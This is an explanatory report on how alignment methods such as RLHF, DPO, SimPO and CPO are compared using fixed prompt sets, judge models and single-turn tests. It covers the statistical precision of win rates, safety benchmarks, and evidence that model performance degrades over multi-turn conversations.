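# How alignment methods are compared: fixed prompt sets, single-turn tests and what they miss

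## How alignment methods are compared today

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make an AI model follow the intentions of its users and developers and avoid harm. A common shorthand for the goal is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Developers apply these methods late in training, when a language model already writes fluent text but has no strong tendency to answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests. To show that a new method improves on older ones, researchers usually run the trained models on a fixed list of prompts, collect one reply to each prompt, and have another language model score the replies. How much anyone can conclude from these scores is in dispute, and it depends a good deal on how researchers run the comparison.

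### The methods

Alignment training normally starts from a supervised baseline, a model trained on example replies but not yet with the method under test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps. First, developers collect pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one, and train a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. Second, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the baseline. The usual algorithm for this second step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

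Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model and trains the language model on the marked pairs themselves. It treats the following quantity as the reward of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the baseline, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the better reply and the worse one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the baseline from the formula and averaged over the length of the reply, $|y|$, counted in tokens (pieces of words):

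$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Training without a second model running alongside saves computing time and memory. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs of replies, only a label marking each reply as desirable or undesirable. These methods are called preference optimisation, which means training a model to favour the replies that people, or a language model standing in for them, preferred.

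### Where the convention came from

Alignment researchers adopted the fixed prompt set from the rest of machine learning. A fixed prompt set, or static benchmark, is a list of test prompts that is the same for every model and does not change in response to a model's replies. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, is an early example. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Much of the evidence for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI work that made RLHF widely known, came instead from hired labellers, who read different models' replies to the same prompt and picked the better one. Their choices were used to calculate a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge, at that time a person, prefers a model's reply to a reference model's.

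Human labellers are slow and expensive, so in 2023 researchers began to replace them with judge models, which are language models that score or compare other models' replies. That year, Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback for experiments on training methods, and Zheng and colleagues published the MT-Bench questions with a study of language models as judges. A length correction for the AlpacaEval test and a harder set, Arena-Hard, followed in 2024, and the SimPO paper used these tests together the same year. In it, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Their best model also ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the replies of two anonymous models. Later authors mainly adopted the automatic tests.

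### One comparison, step by step

For example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO) in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and compare it with nine other methods.

All ten methods start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Meta had already put this model through some preference training, so the comparison measures what each method adds. All ten also learn from the same preference data, which Meng's group released. The prompts come from the UltraFeedback collection, the Llama model itself wrote the replies, and a reward model scored them. Preferences in such data often come from models rather than people. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work with the individual ratings in the original UltraFeedback set, state in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that language models produced them. However,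 Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the set in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* as some 61,000 human preference triples.

Researchers then train a separate copy of the model with each method. The learning rate, $\beta$ and other settings have to differ between methods, and Xiao and colleagues stress that results depend heavily on how well these settings are tuned. Tuning some methods better than others therefore makes the comparison less fair.

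The testing follows. AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions from five older datasets. The model writes one reply to each, and the judge compares it with a reply by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Because judges tend to favour long replies, researchers report a length-controlled win rate next to the raw one, which adjusts for the effect of length on the judge's preference. Xiao and colleagues give the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena as 0.98 for the adjusted figure and 0.93 for the raw one. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, which its makers selected from Chatbot Arena; the reference replies come from a GPT-4 version of March 2023. These are Yang and colleagues' results for the starting model and four of the ten methods, in per cent:

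| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 (17.8–20.7) |
| KTO | 17.72 | 17.40 | 23.1 (22.1–24.2) |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

All four methods clearly beat the model they started from. The order of the top methods is much less certain. The Arena-Hard confidence intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap, and CPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is four or five prompts out of 805, well within sampling error.

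The full protocol has a third part, MT-Bench, which Yang and colleagues leave out. It contains 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. The judge scores each answer out of 10 without seeing a reference model's reply, and researchers average the scores over both turns. Pang and colleagues, who trained from a less finished version of Llama-3-8B, report 4.82 for the supervised baseline, 5.94 for DPO, 6.03 for KTO, 6.09 for SimPO and 6.17 for their own method, MixDPO. The three established methods, DPO, KTO and SimPO, all beat the baseline by more than a point but differ from each other by at most 0.15.

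MT-Bench is the only part of the protocol that tests conversation. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are single-turn tests, which score one reply to one prompt. A multi-turn test scores a model over two or more exchanges, and MT-Bench has two. *S-SPPO* (2026), which proposes another training method, lists MT-Bench as the test of "multi-turn reasoning and conversation quality". But each follow-up question is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on the model's first answer, and averaging the scores for the two turns hides any drop from the first to the second.

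### How far the protocol has spread

More than two years after the SimPO paper, researchers still borrow from every stage of its setup. Xiao and colleagues reuse the starting models, preference data and hyperparameters. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trains on preference data from the SimPO team and tests only on AlpacaEval 2. Pang and colleagues download the models that the SimPO team released, so they don't have to retrain most of the competing methods. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) reuses even the scores, arguing that a comparison with SimPO in one setup is enough because the SimPO paper had already compared SimPO with all the other methods.

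Such borrowing works only if scores are comparable across papers, and often they are not. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2 in Xiao and colleagues' table and 13.47% in Yang and colleagues', although the model and the 805 prompts are the same. A difference in the judge probably accounts for much of the gap. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* seems to allow for this, since it keeps a separate column of GPT-4 verdicts for the comparison with SimPO's published figures and uses a Llama judge for its other results. The reference model matters at least as much. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports that a model trained with SimPO won 95.5% of 805 comparisons against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Against GPT-4-Turbo, SimPO's raw win rate in the table above is 23.48%.

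A single paper at least compares all methods under the same conditions. Even then, one method may beat another on one test and lose to it on an equally good test, which is called a ranking reversal. On the Llama-3 base model, Xiao and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 28.0% for SimPO and 16.9% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 13.5% and DPO scored 18.6%. With a Mistral base model, SimPO won on both tests. A study that used only one of these tests and one of these models could therefore have favored either method.

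Summaries tend to hide differences between benchmarks. Pang and colleagues write that MixDPO consistently outperforms the other methods across two base models and three benchmarks. Their table shows large gains on AlpacaEval 2, where MixDPO scores 14.42% with Llama-3-8B and plain DPO scores 9.37%. But on Arena-Hard, with the same model, MixDPO scores 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%.

Papers also disagree about whether these methods beat the supervised baseline on Arena-Hard. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a re-test of the SimPO team's released Llama-3 models with GPT-4.1 as judge, in which every preference-optimisation method scored below the baseline. Pang and colleagues had used the same models, the same version of Arena-Hard and the same judge, and found 3.9% for the baseline and 20.2% for SimPO. *LSC-DPO* reports almost the same score for SimPO, 20.1%, so the disagreement must be about the baseline's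 score. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, and I would not take either side without a third run. *LSC-DPO* responds to its result by making AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench its main tests. It is open about the reason, but the change gives less weight to the one benchmark on which the methods had done badly.

### Tests of safety

Harmlessness tests are built the same way but scored differently. The tester sends the model a list of dangerous requests, one at a time, and measures the share it refuses (the refusal rate) or complies with (the harmful compliance rate). In a typical example, Xiao and colleagues used DPO to train models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of reply pairs with safety labels, always marking the safer reply as the preferred one. They then sent each model the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench and used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, to label the replies safe or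 unsafe.

With plain DPO, 45.2% of the Mistral model's replies were safe. Cutting the longer reply in each training pair to the length of the shorter one raised the share to 82.1%. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that safe and unsafe replies usually differ in the first few words, where a refusal either begins or does not, and that the cut gives those words more weight. The test is narrow, however, because AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

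### How common single-turn tests are

The best available count comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions, 186 (89%) are based on data fixed before the test begins, and 166 (79%) use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure.

The reviewers searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, along with a preprint library, for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming". They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark and coded the rest in batches until new patterns stopped appearing, at about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark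 exist, but the result is neither a complete count nor a random sample, and the reviewers ask readers to treat the counts as "indicative trends". The 68% figure is a share of published designs, not of the tests that people carry out, because an obscure benchmark counts as much as one that every laboratory runs. The margin is wide enough that modest coding errors would not change the overall finding. For general helpfulness, this report has no comparable count, only the papers that follow the SimPO protocol.

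### The practice at its more careful

Some comparisons measure more than a single win rate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity. ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, combines supervised training and preference training in one step and needs no reference model. The paper also tests best-of-16 sampling, in which the baseline generates 16 replies and a reward model picks one.

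All methods started from the same supervised version of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, and were trained on the same mix of general and safety preferences. A second set of runs used the Qwen2 model family. For most qualities, the judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, assessed whether a reply was at least as good as a reference answer. Each method was tested on prompts that resembled its training data and on prompts that did not, and the difference between the two scores served as the measure of how well it generalised. The safety evaluation counted both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones as errors, so a model could not score well by refusing everything.

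The test on unfamiliar prompts changed the picture most. These are the percentages of harmful requests that each model answered, with replies sampled at the higher of the study's two randomness settings:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (as in training) | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
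| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

On familiar prompts, the four training methods score within seven points of each other, and KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On new prompts, models trained with KTO and ORPO answer between a quarter and a half of the harmful requests, while those trained with PPO and DPO answer far fewer. None of the four methods achieved its safety through many needless refusals, which stayed at about 5% or less. The gap between the baseline and the four methods is harder to interpret because the baseline was trained on no safety data, so the difference could come from the method, the data or both.

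No method was best on every measure. DPO and KTO maintained factuality best on new prompts, but both tended to be wordier than the baseline. DPO was the most proactive, partly because its replies were long, and PPO balanced proactivity and brevity best. A single win rate would have combined these separate results into one number.

Three human annotators also gave 1,920 verdicts as a check on the judge, which agreed with them in 98.4% of cases on harmful compliance, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The agreement on conciseness is weak, since there are only two possible verdicts and random guessing would match the annotators about half the time. The replies in this check came from four other models, including the judge itself, rather than from the small models that the study compares.

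The study by Janiak and colleagues shares most of its gaps with other comparisons of alignment methods. They tested small models, and only one size from each family. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs; *Less Data, Better Alignment*, by contrast, averages over four runs. Every test also ends after a single turn, and this limitation is clearest for proactivity. They introduce proactivity as a dialogue system's ability to take the initiative and guide a conversation, but they measure whether a model that refuses one harmful request also offers a better alternative in the same reply.

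## The case for fixed prompts and single replies

Alignment researchers use fixed prompt sets partly out of habit, but there is also a serious argument for them. The researcher controls what each model sees, the test costs little to run, and other laboratories can repeat it. A defender can also argue that a model whose first reply is harmful has already failed, and that the test matches the training because most preference data also consist of single replies. Some of these points justify using such tests to compare alignment methods, while others justify only regression testing, which means re-running the same tests after every change to see whether anything has become worse.

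### Control, cost and repeatability

The strongest argument for fixed prompts and single replies is that they make comparisons easier to control. If two models start from the same baseline, learn from the same preference data and answer the same 805 prompts, any difference between their scores must come from the training method, its settings or chance. Conversations are harder to control because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer. After one exchange, the two models are answering different questions, and the gap between their scores may reflect that difference.

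Giving every model the same prompts can still put some at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives the example of HELM, a Stanford test suite that uses the same prompt format for every company's models. Anthropic had trained its Claude models on a particular dialogue format, and without it Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic replies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, relabelling the options from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about 5%. These problems mostly affect comparisons between companies, because methods that start from the same model can easily share a prompt format.

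Automatic tests on fixed prompts cost much less than human evaluation. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, estimates that testing one model costs $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench. Chatbot Arena collects more than 10,000 human votes per model, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that live human evaluation is too expensive to use during model development. Anthropic's human comparisons required paid crowdworkers, custom web interfaces and careful instructions, and the results could vary with the raters' creativity and motivation. A researcher can check every training run with an automatic test, whereas longer tests cost more.

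Fixed prompts also let outsiders find mistakes. *LSC-DPO* and Pang and colleagues report conflicting Arena-Hard scores for the supervised baseline. People noticed the conflict because both groups had run the same models on the same prompts. If each group had held its own free-form conversations, nobody could have told an error from an ordinary difference between conversations.

But scores can still change when the prompt set is fixed. Yang and colleagues note that the original AlpacaEval 2 judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has been deprecated, and their later experiments use GPT-4.1 instead. Their method, CPO, has a raw win rate of 25.15% in the main results and 28.36% in the later ones. The average reply is also shorter in the later results, so the judge is not the only difference.

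### First replies and training data

The argument that a bad first reply is already a failure has a simple mathematical form. Let $q_t$ be the per-turn failure rate, the chance that a model fails at turn $t$ provided it has not failed before. The chance that it fails at some point in a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$F=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-q_t)\ \ge\ q_1$$

A single-turn test estimates $q_1$, and $F$ cannot be lower than $q_1$, whatever the model does in later turns. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies and then sent it harmful requests from two public lists. An automatic classifier labelled 83.06% of the replies harmless. The remaining replies, about one in six, are enough to show a safety problem without a longer test.

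This can justify rejecting a model, but it does not rank methods. A method with a first-turn failure rate of 2% may still fail more often over a whole conversation than a method with 5%, because the inequality does not limit failures on later turns. The test also separates methods poorly once most models pass. In the same study, when training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, all nine methods produced between 97.35% and 99.67% harmless replies. For helpfulness, a poor first reply matters less because the user can ask again.

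Single-turn tests do match the training data for DPO and its relatives, because these methods' losses contain no term for what happens after the reply. The tests therefore show whether the optimisation did what it was set up to do, and a method that fails them has little to recommend it. However, a test that closely matches the training data reveals little about how a method generalises. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, the four training methods performed similarly on familiar harmful requests and very differently on new ones. Some human preferences also come from conversations rather than isolated replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with two models in open-ended dialogue and chose the better response.

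### How precise a win rate is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used. A win rate is then only an estimate. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and 1.5 points at 25%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured win rate of 25% is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 22% and 28%. These figures are slightly pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the model either wins or loses each prompt, while AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability, and fractional scores vary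 less.

Comparing two methods involves two such errors. If each model had answered a different set of prompts, the variances would simply add up. When both answer the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other on each prompt. It is the same reason why it is fairer to compare two students on one exam than on exams from different years. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal errors, the error of the difference is no larger than the error of a single score.

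Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found something close to this on many tests and suggests it as a rule of thumb. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the rule also holds for a judge's preferences.

### A lead of 0.55 points

Yang and colleagues claim the best results among the methods they compare, partly because CPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 0.55 points higher than DPO's 24.60%. They give no error bars for this test. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. If their correlation were 0.5, it would be about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from a 2.4-point lead for DPO to a 3.5-point lead for CPO. A 0.55-point lead would be statistically significant only if the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts, which is implausible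 for two separately trained models.

Miller also gives a formula for how many prompts a test needs. To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the per-prompt difference between the two models. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. At the win rates of CPO and DPO, and with a correlation of 0.5, AlpacaEval 2 can reliably detect differences of about 4.3 points. Detecting 0.55 points would take roughly 48,000 prompts.

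Researchers can also reduce the error without writing new prompts, by averaging over several replies to each prompt. This reduces the noise from the particular reply a model happens to generate, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging together lower the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Ten replies per prompt would raise the cost of AlpacaEval 2 from about $10 to about $100, which is still much less than the cost of a human study.

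Yang and colleagues have better evidence for CPO than the 0.55 points. On Arena-Hard, the 90% intervals of CPO and DPO do not overlap. The researchers also deliberately spoiled the starting model by training it on rejected replies, then applied DPO and CPO to it. Their theory predicts that DPO will do badly in this case, and CPO led by 5.1 to 7.9 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at least 2.6 standard errors even without pairing. The fixed test worked here as its defenders say it can, because the researchers changed one thing and the effect was large.

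Even published error bars can be too small. Miller points out that related questions are not independent observations, and that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Arena-Hard draws two prompts from each of 250 topics and has the judge compare each pair of replies in both orders, so its 1,000 verdicts per model probably contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

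### Agreement with human votes

Precision is of little use if the judge and people prefer different replies. When researchers introduced the automatic tests, they checked them against Chatbot Arena, with encouraging results. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two replies. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The correction also made it harder to raise a model's score by changing the length of its replies. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when asked for concise answers to 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

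Li, Chiang and colleagues compared three tests on 20 leading models in April 2024. They counted a pair of models as separated when the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.932 |

In one comparison, a set of 250 prompts picked at random from real ChatGPT conversations had a rank correlation with human votes of only 0.455, while 250 prompts selected from the same source for difficulty and specificity had a correlation of 0.915. This supports the defenders of fixed prompts, since a carefully chosen list predicted human votes much better than a random sample of real requests.

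These checks cover models from different companies, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo down to much weaker open models. An alignment paper usually compares versions of one small model that differ by a few points. A test can rank the varied models almost perfectly and still order these similar versions more or less at random. The correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval was 0.98 over the 38 models and 0.919 over the 20 leading ones. A lower correlation is expected when the models are closer together, although the two studies may differ in other ways.

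When Dubois and colleagues applied the length correction to the public leaderboard, two Mistral models trained with DPO and KTO each fell eight places. Their replies were about a quarter longer than the reference model's. The uncorrected win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with human votes, even though it favoured the models whose training researchers wanted to evaluate.

These results date from 2024, and both the models and the judges have changed since. The newer check by Janiak and colleagues tested individual verdicts rather than rankings, and agreement with people varied widely across the qualities judged.

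### Comparing methods or checking for regressions

The case for fixed prompts is very strong in regression testing. A developer who changes a model wants a quick warning if something has broken, so the prompts don't have to represent everything users do. The developer can keep the prompts and judge constant and investigate any large drop. But a score can mislead without a second check. Anthropic once found that some of its models scored exactly zero on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions at all. The score had looked like progress until a colleague suggested checking for this.

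Comparing methods takes more evidence than comparing two finished models, because the same method can produce a different model each time it is used. The standard errors above apply only to the finished models and don't account for how the results might change if researchers trained both again. Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training. On one question-answering test, these pairs differed significantly more often than chance would predict, although on another test they did so less often. A single training run per method therefore cannot show whether a small lead would remain after retraining, however many prompts the test has.

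A method's score also depends on its settings. CPO has an extra parameter, $\gamma$, which controls how strongly training enforces the preferences. In Yang and colleagues' later experiments, CPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 20.45% to 28.36% depending on $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ one step, from 0.25 to 0.30, lowered the win rate by 2 points, almost four times the lead over DPO. The main results use 0.25, which is also the best value on these same 805 prompts. Keeping the prompts fixed doesn't correct for this, and it makes it easy to tune a method to the test.

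The argument from control therefore supports comparing methods, but only when the gap is several points wide, holds up across training runs and isn't due to more careful tuning of one method. Low cost helps indirectly if researchers use the savings to pay for repeated runs. Even then, the result covers only first replies to a particular sort of prompt, and critics reply that researchers have sacrificed validity for comparability.

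A test must also be sensitive enough for either purpose, and MT-Bench often isn't. Li, Yin and colleagues write that it doesn't separate methods well, because it has few questions and the judge scores each answer on its own. In their results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seven existing methods score between 7.73 and 7.91 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Their own method beats SimPO by 9.2 points on Arena-Hard and by 0.01 on MT-Bench. The methods may really be about equally good at what MT-Bench measures, but with so few questions it would be hard to tell.

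They regard AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as more reliable than MT-Bench, which is reasonable if the aim is to tell methods apart. But relying on those two loses MT-Bench's second turn, and Arena-Hard's prompts were chosen from a pool that had already been stripped of all multi-turn conversations.

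## The case that failures build up over a conversation

Critics of single-turn tests argue that researchers should score whole conversations, because they doubt that a model's tenth reply fails about as often as its first. If it did, leaving multi-turn conversations out of a test would do little harm. The critics' case starts from how a language model produces a reply.

### What a first prompt leaves out

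At each turn, a model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and writes the next reply. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ is the model's reply, then

$$y_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid u_1,y_1,\dots,u_{t-1},y_{t-1},u_t)$$

At the first turn there is no history, only $u_1$, so a single-turn test samples only how the model behaves without any history. Increasing the number of prompts from 805 to 48,000 would shrink the error bars, but the test would still include no replies that follow an earlier reply.

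A model's earlier replies become part of its later input, so it may treat a wrong guess at turn 2 as settled at turn 3. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a version of this called self-conditioning, in which past errors in the transcript make further errors more likely. When the researchers removed older turns so that the model saw fewer of its own mistakes, it kept working correctly for longer. They could remove those turns because the model didn't need them to continue the task.

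In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one in ordinary conversations. They took 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these answers would probably have changed anyway, because the models' output varied between runs even at the lowest randomness setting. The shorter transcript doesn't explain the higher average, because on a subset of 264 conversations, placeholders as long as the original replies helped just as much as short ones.

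The gain from erasing a model's replies is small compared with the loss from spreading a task over several turns, which ranged from 0.137 to 0.224 for the five models in the study. It is also a net figure, because erasing the replies removes useful work along with the mistakes. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. A model's own replies therefore cause some later failures, but far from all of them.

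### How small risks add up

Statisticians call the per-turn failure rate, $q_t$, the hazard and use it to study how long patients live or machines run. The probability that a model gets through two turns without failing is $(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$. Extending this product to turn $T$ and subtracting it from 1 gives the earlier formula for $F$, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation. The formula holds even if the turns aren't independent, because each $q_t$ is the chance of failing at turn $t$ given that the model hasn't failed before.

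Suppose that method A produces a model that fails at 2% of turns throughout. Method B produces a model that fails at 0.5% on the first turn, and its rate rises by 0.25 percentage points with each later turn. These numbers are invented. The share of conversations with at least one failure would be:

| Length of conversation | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 turns | 9.6% | 4.9% |
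| 10 turns | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| 13 turns | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 20 turns | 33.2% | 44.3% |

B looks four times safer than A on the first turn, but over 20 turns it fails in more conversations. A single-turn test cannot detect this reversal, and a ten-turn test would miss it too. B's per-turn failure rate overtakes A's after turn 7, but its lower rate in the early turns keeps its total number of failed conversations below A's until turn 13.

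Which method is better then depends on how long people's conversations last. If four in five conversations lasted 5 turns and the rest lasted 20, B would fail in 12.8% of them and A in 14.3%, so B, which did better on the single-turn test, would be the better method. It also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting a whole conversation as a failure because of one bad reply makes sense if that reply explains how to make a weapon, since the information can't be taken back. But it exaggerates the harm if the model forgets a formatting rule once and follows it again at the next turn.

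Researchers can estimate $q_t$ by dividing the number of failures at turn $t$ by the number of conversations that reached that turn without a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for models that accept images, uses this estimate to compare the trained model with its base model over ten turns. The trained model stayed safe for longer at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But a comparison with the base model cannot show whether two competing methods would swap ranks, as A and B do.

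### Early guesses that models never revise

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message and split each into pieces, called shards. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

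A small language model simulates the user. It picks the shard that best fits the conversation and rewords it. The conversation ends when the model under test gives a correct answer or no shards are left to reveal, so the model under test often gets several attempts.

Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They summarise the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, but the average relative loss over all models and six kinds of task was larger, at 39%. When they put all the shards into a single message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

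The models kept most of their peak ability. Each model attempted every task ten times, and its 90th-percentile score fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. A model that solves a task in one conversation may therefore fail the next time it has the same conversation.

The researchers think models fail because they offer complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on those answers when new facts arrive. In one experiment that supports this well, the user repeated every shard in a single message at the end of each conversation. GPT-4o solved 76.6% of tasks this way, compared with 90.9% when it received the list of shards at the start. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchanges seem to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

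Splitting a task across turns doesn't always make models do worse. Two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time about as well as one that arrived whole, because they could translate each part separately. Performance seems to drop when a new fact changes the whole answer.

Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues tested five models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 0.137, and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164. These tests cover mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, so they provide evidence about helpfulness but little about harmful replies.

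### Instructions that fade

A model may stop following a clear instruction that the user gave at the start of a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The researchers collected instructions about form and style from real chat logs, such as avoiding pronouns or answering in a snarky tone, and kept those that a judge model could check. A language model wrote the users' questions in advance, based on descriptions of imaginary people and their daily activities. The questions don't depend on the replies, so every model receives the same 50 messages in a given conversation. Researchers can therefore test long conversations with a fixed prompt set, although each model's history still contains its own replies.

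Accuracy across 11 models fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last when the user gave one instruction at the start. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions at the start, and by 63% when the user began with one and added two more later. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier conditions but 40% when instructions were added over the conversation.

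The 63% partly reflects a harder task, because the model has to follow one instruction at the first turn and three at the last. In a fairer comparison, with all three instructions in force, models did worse when they had received them one by one than when they had them from the start. Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, though it then fell again, and faster than before. Since this recovery happened even at turn 41, the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the failures.

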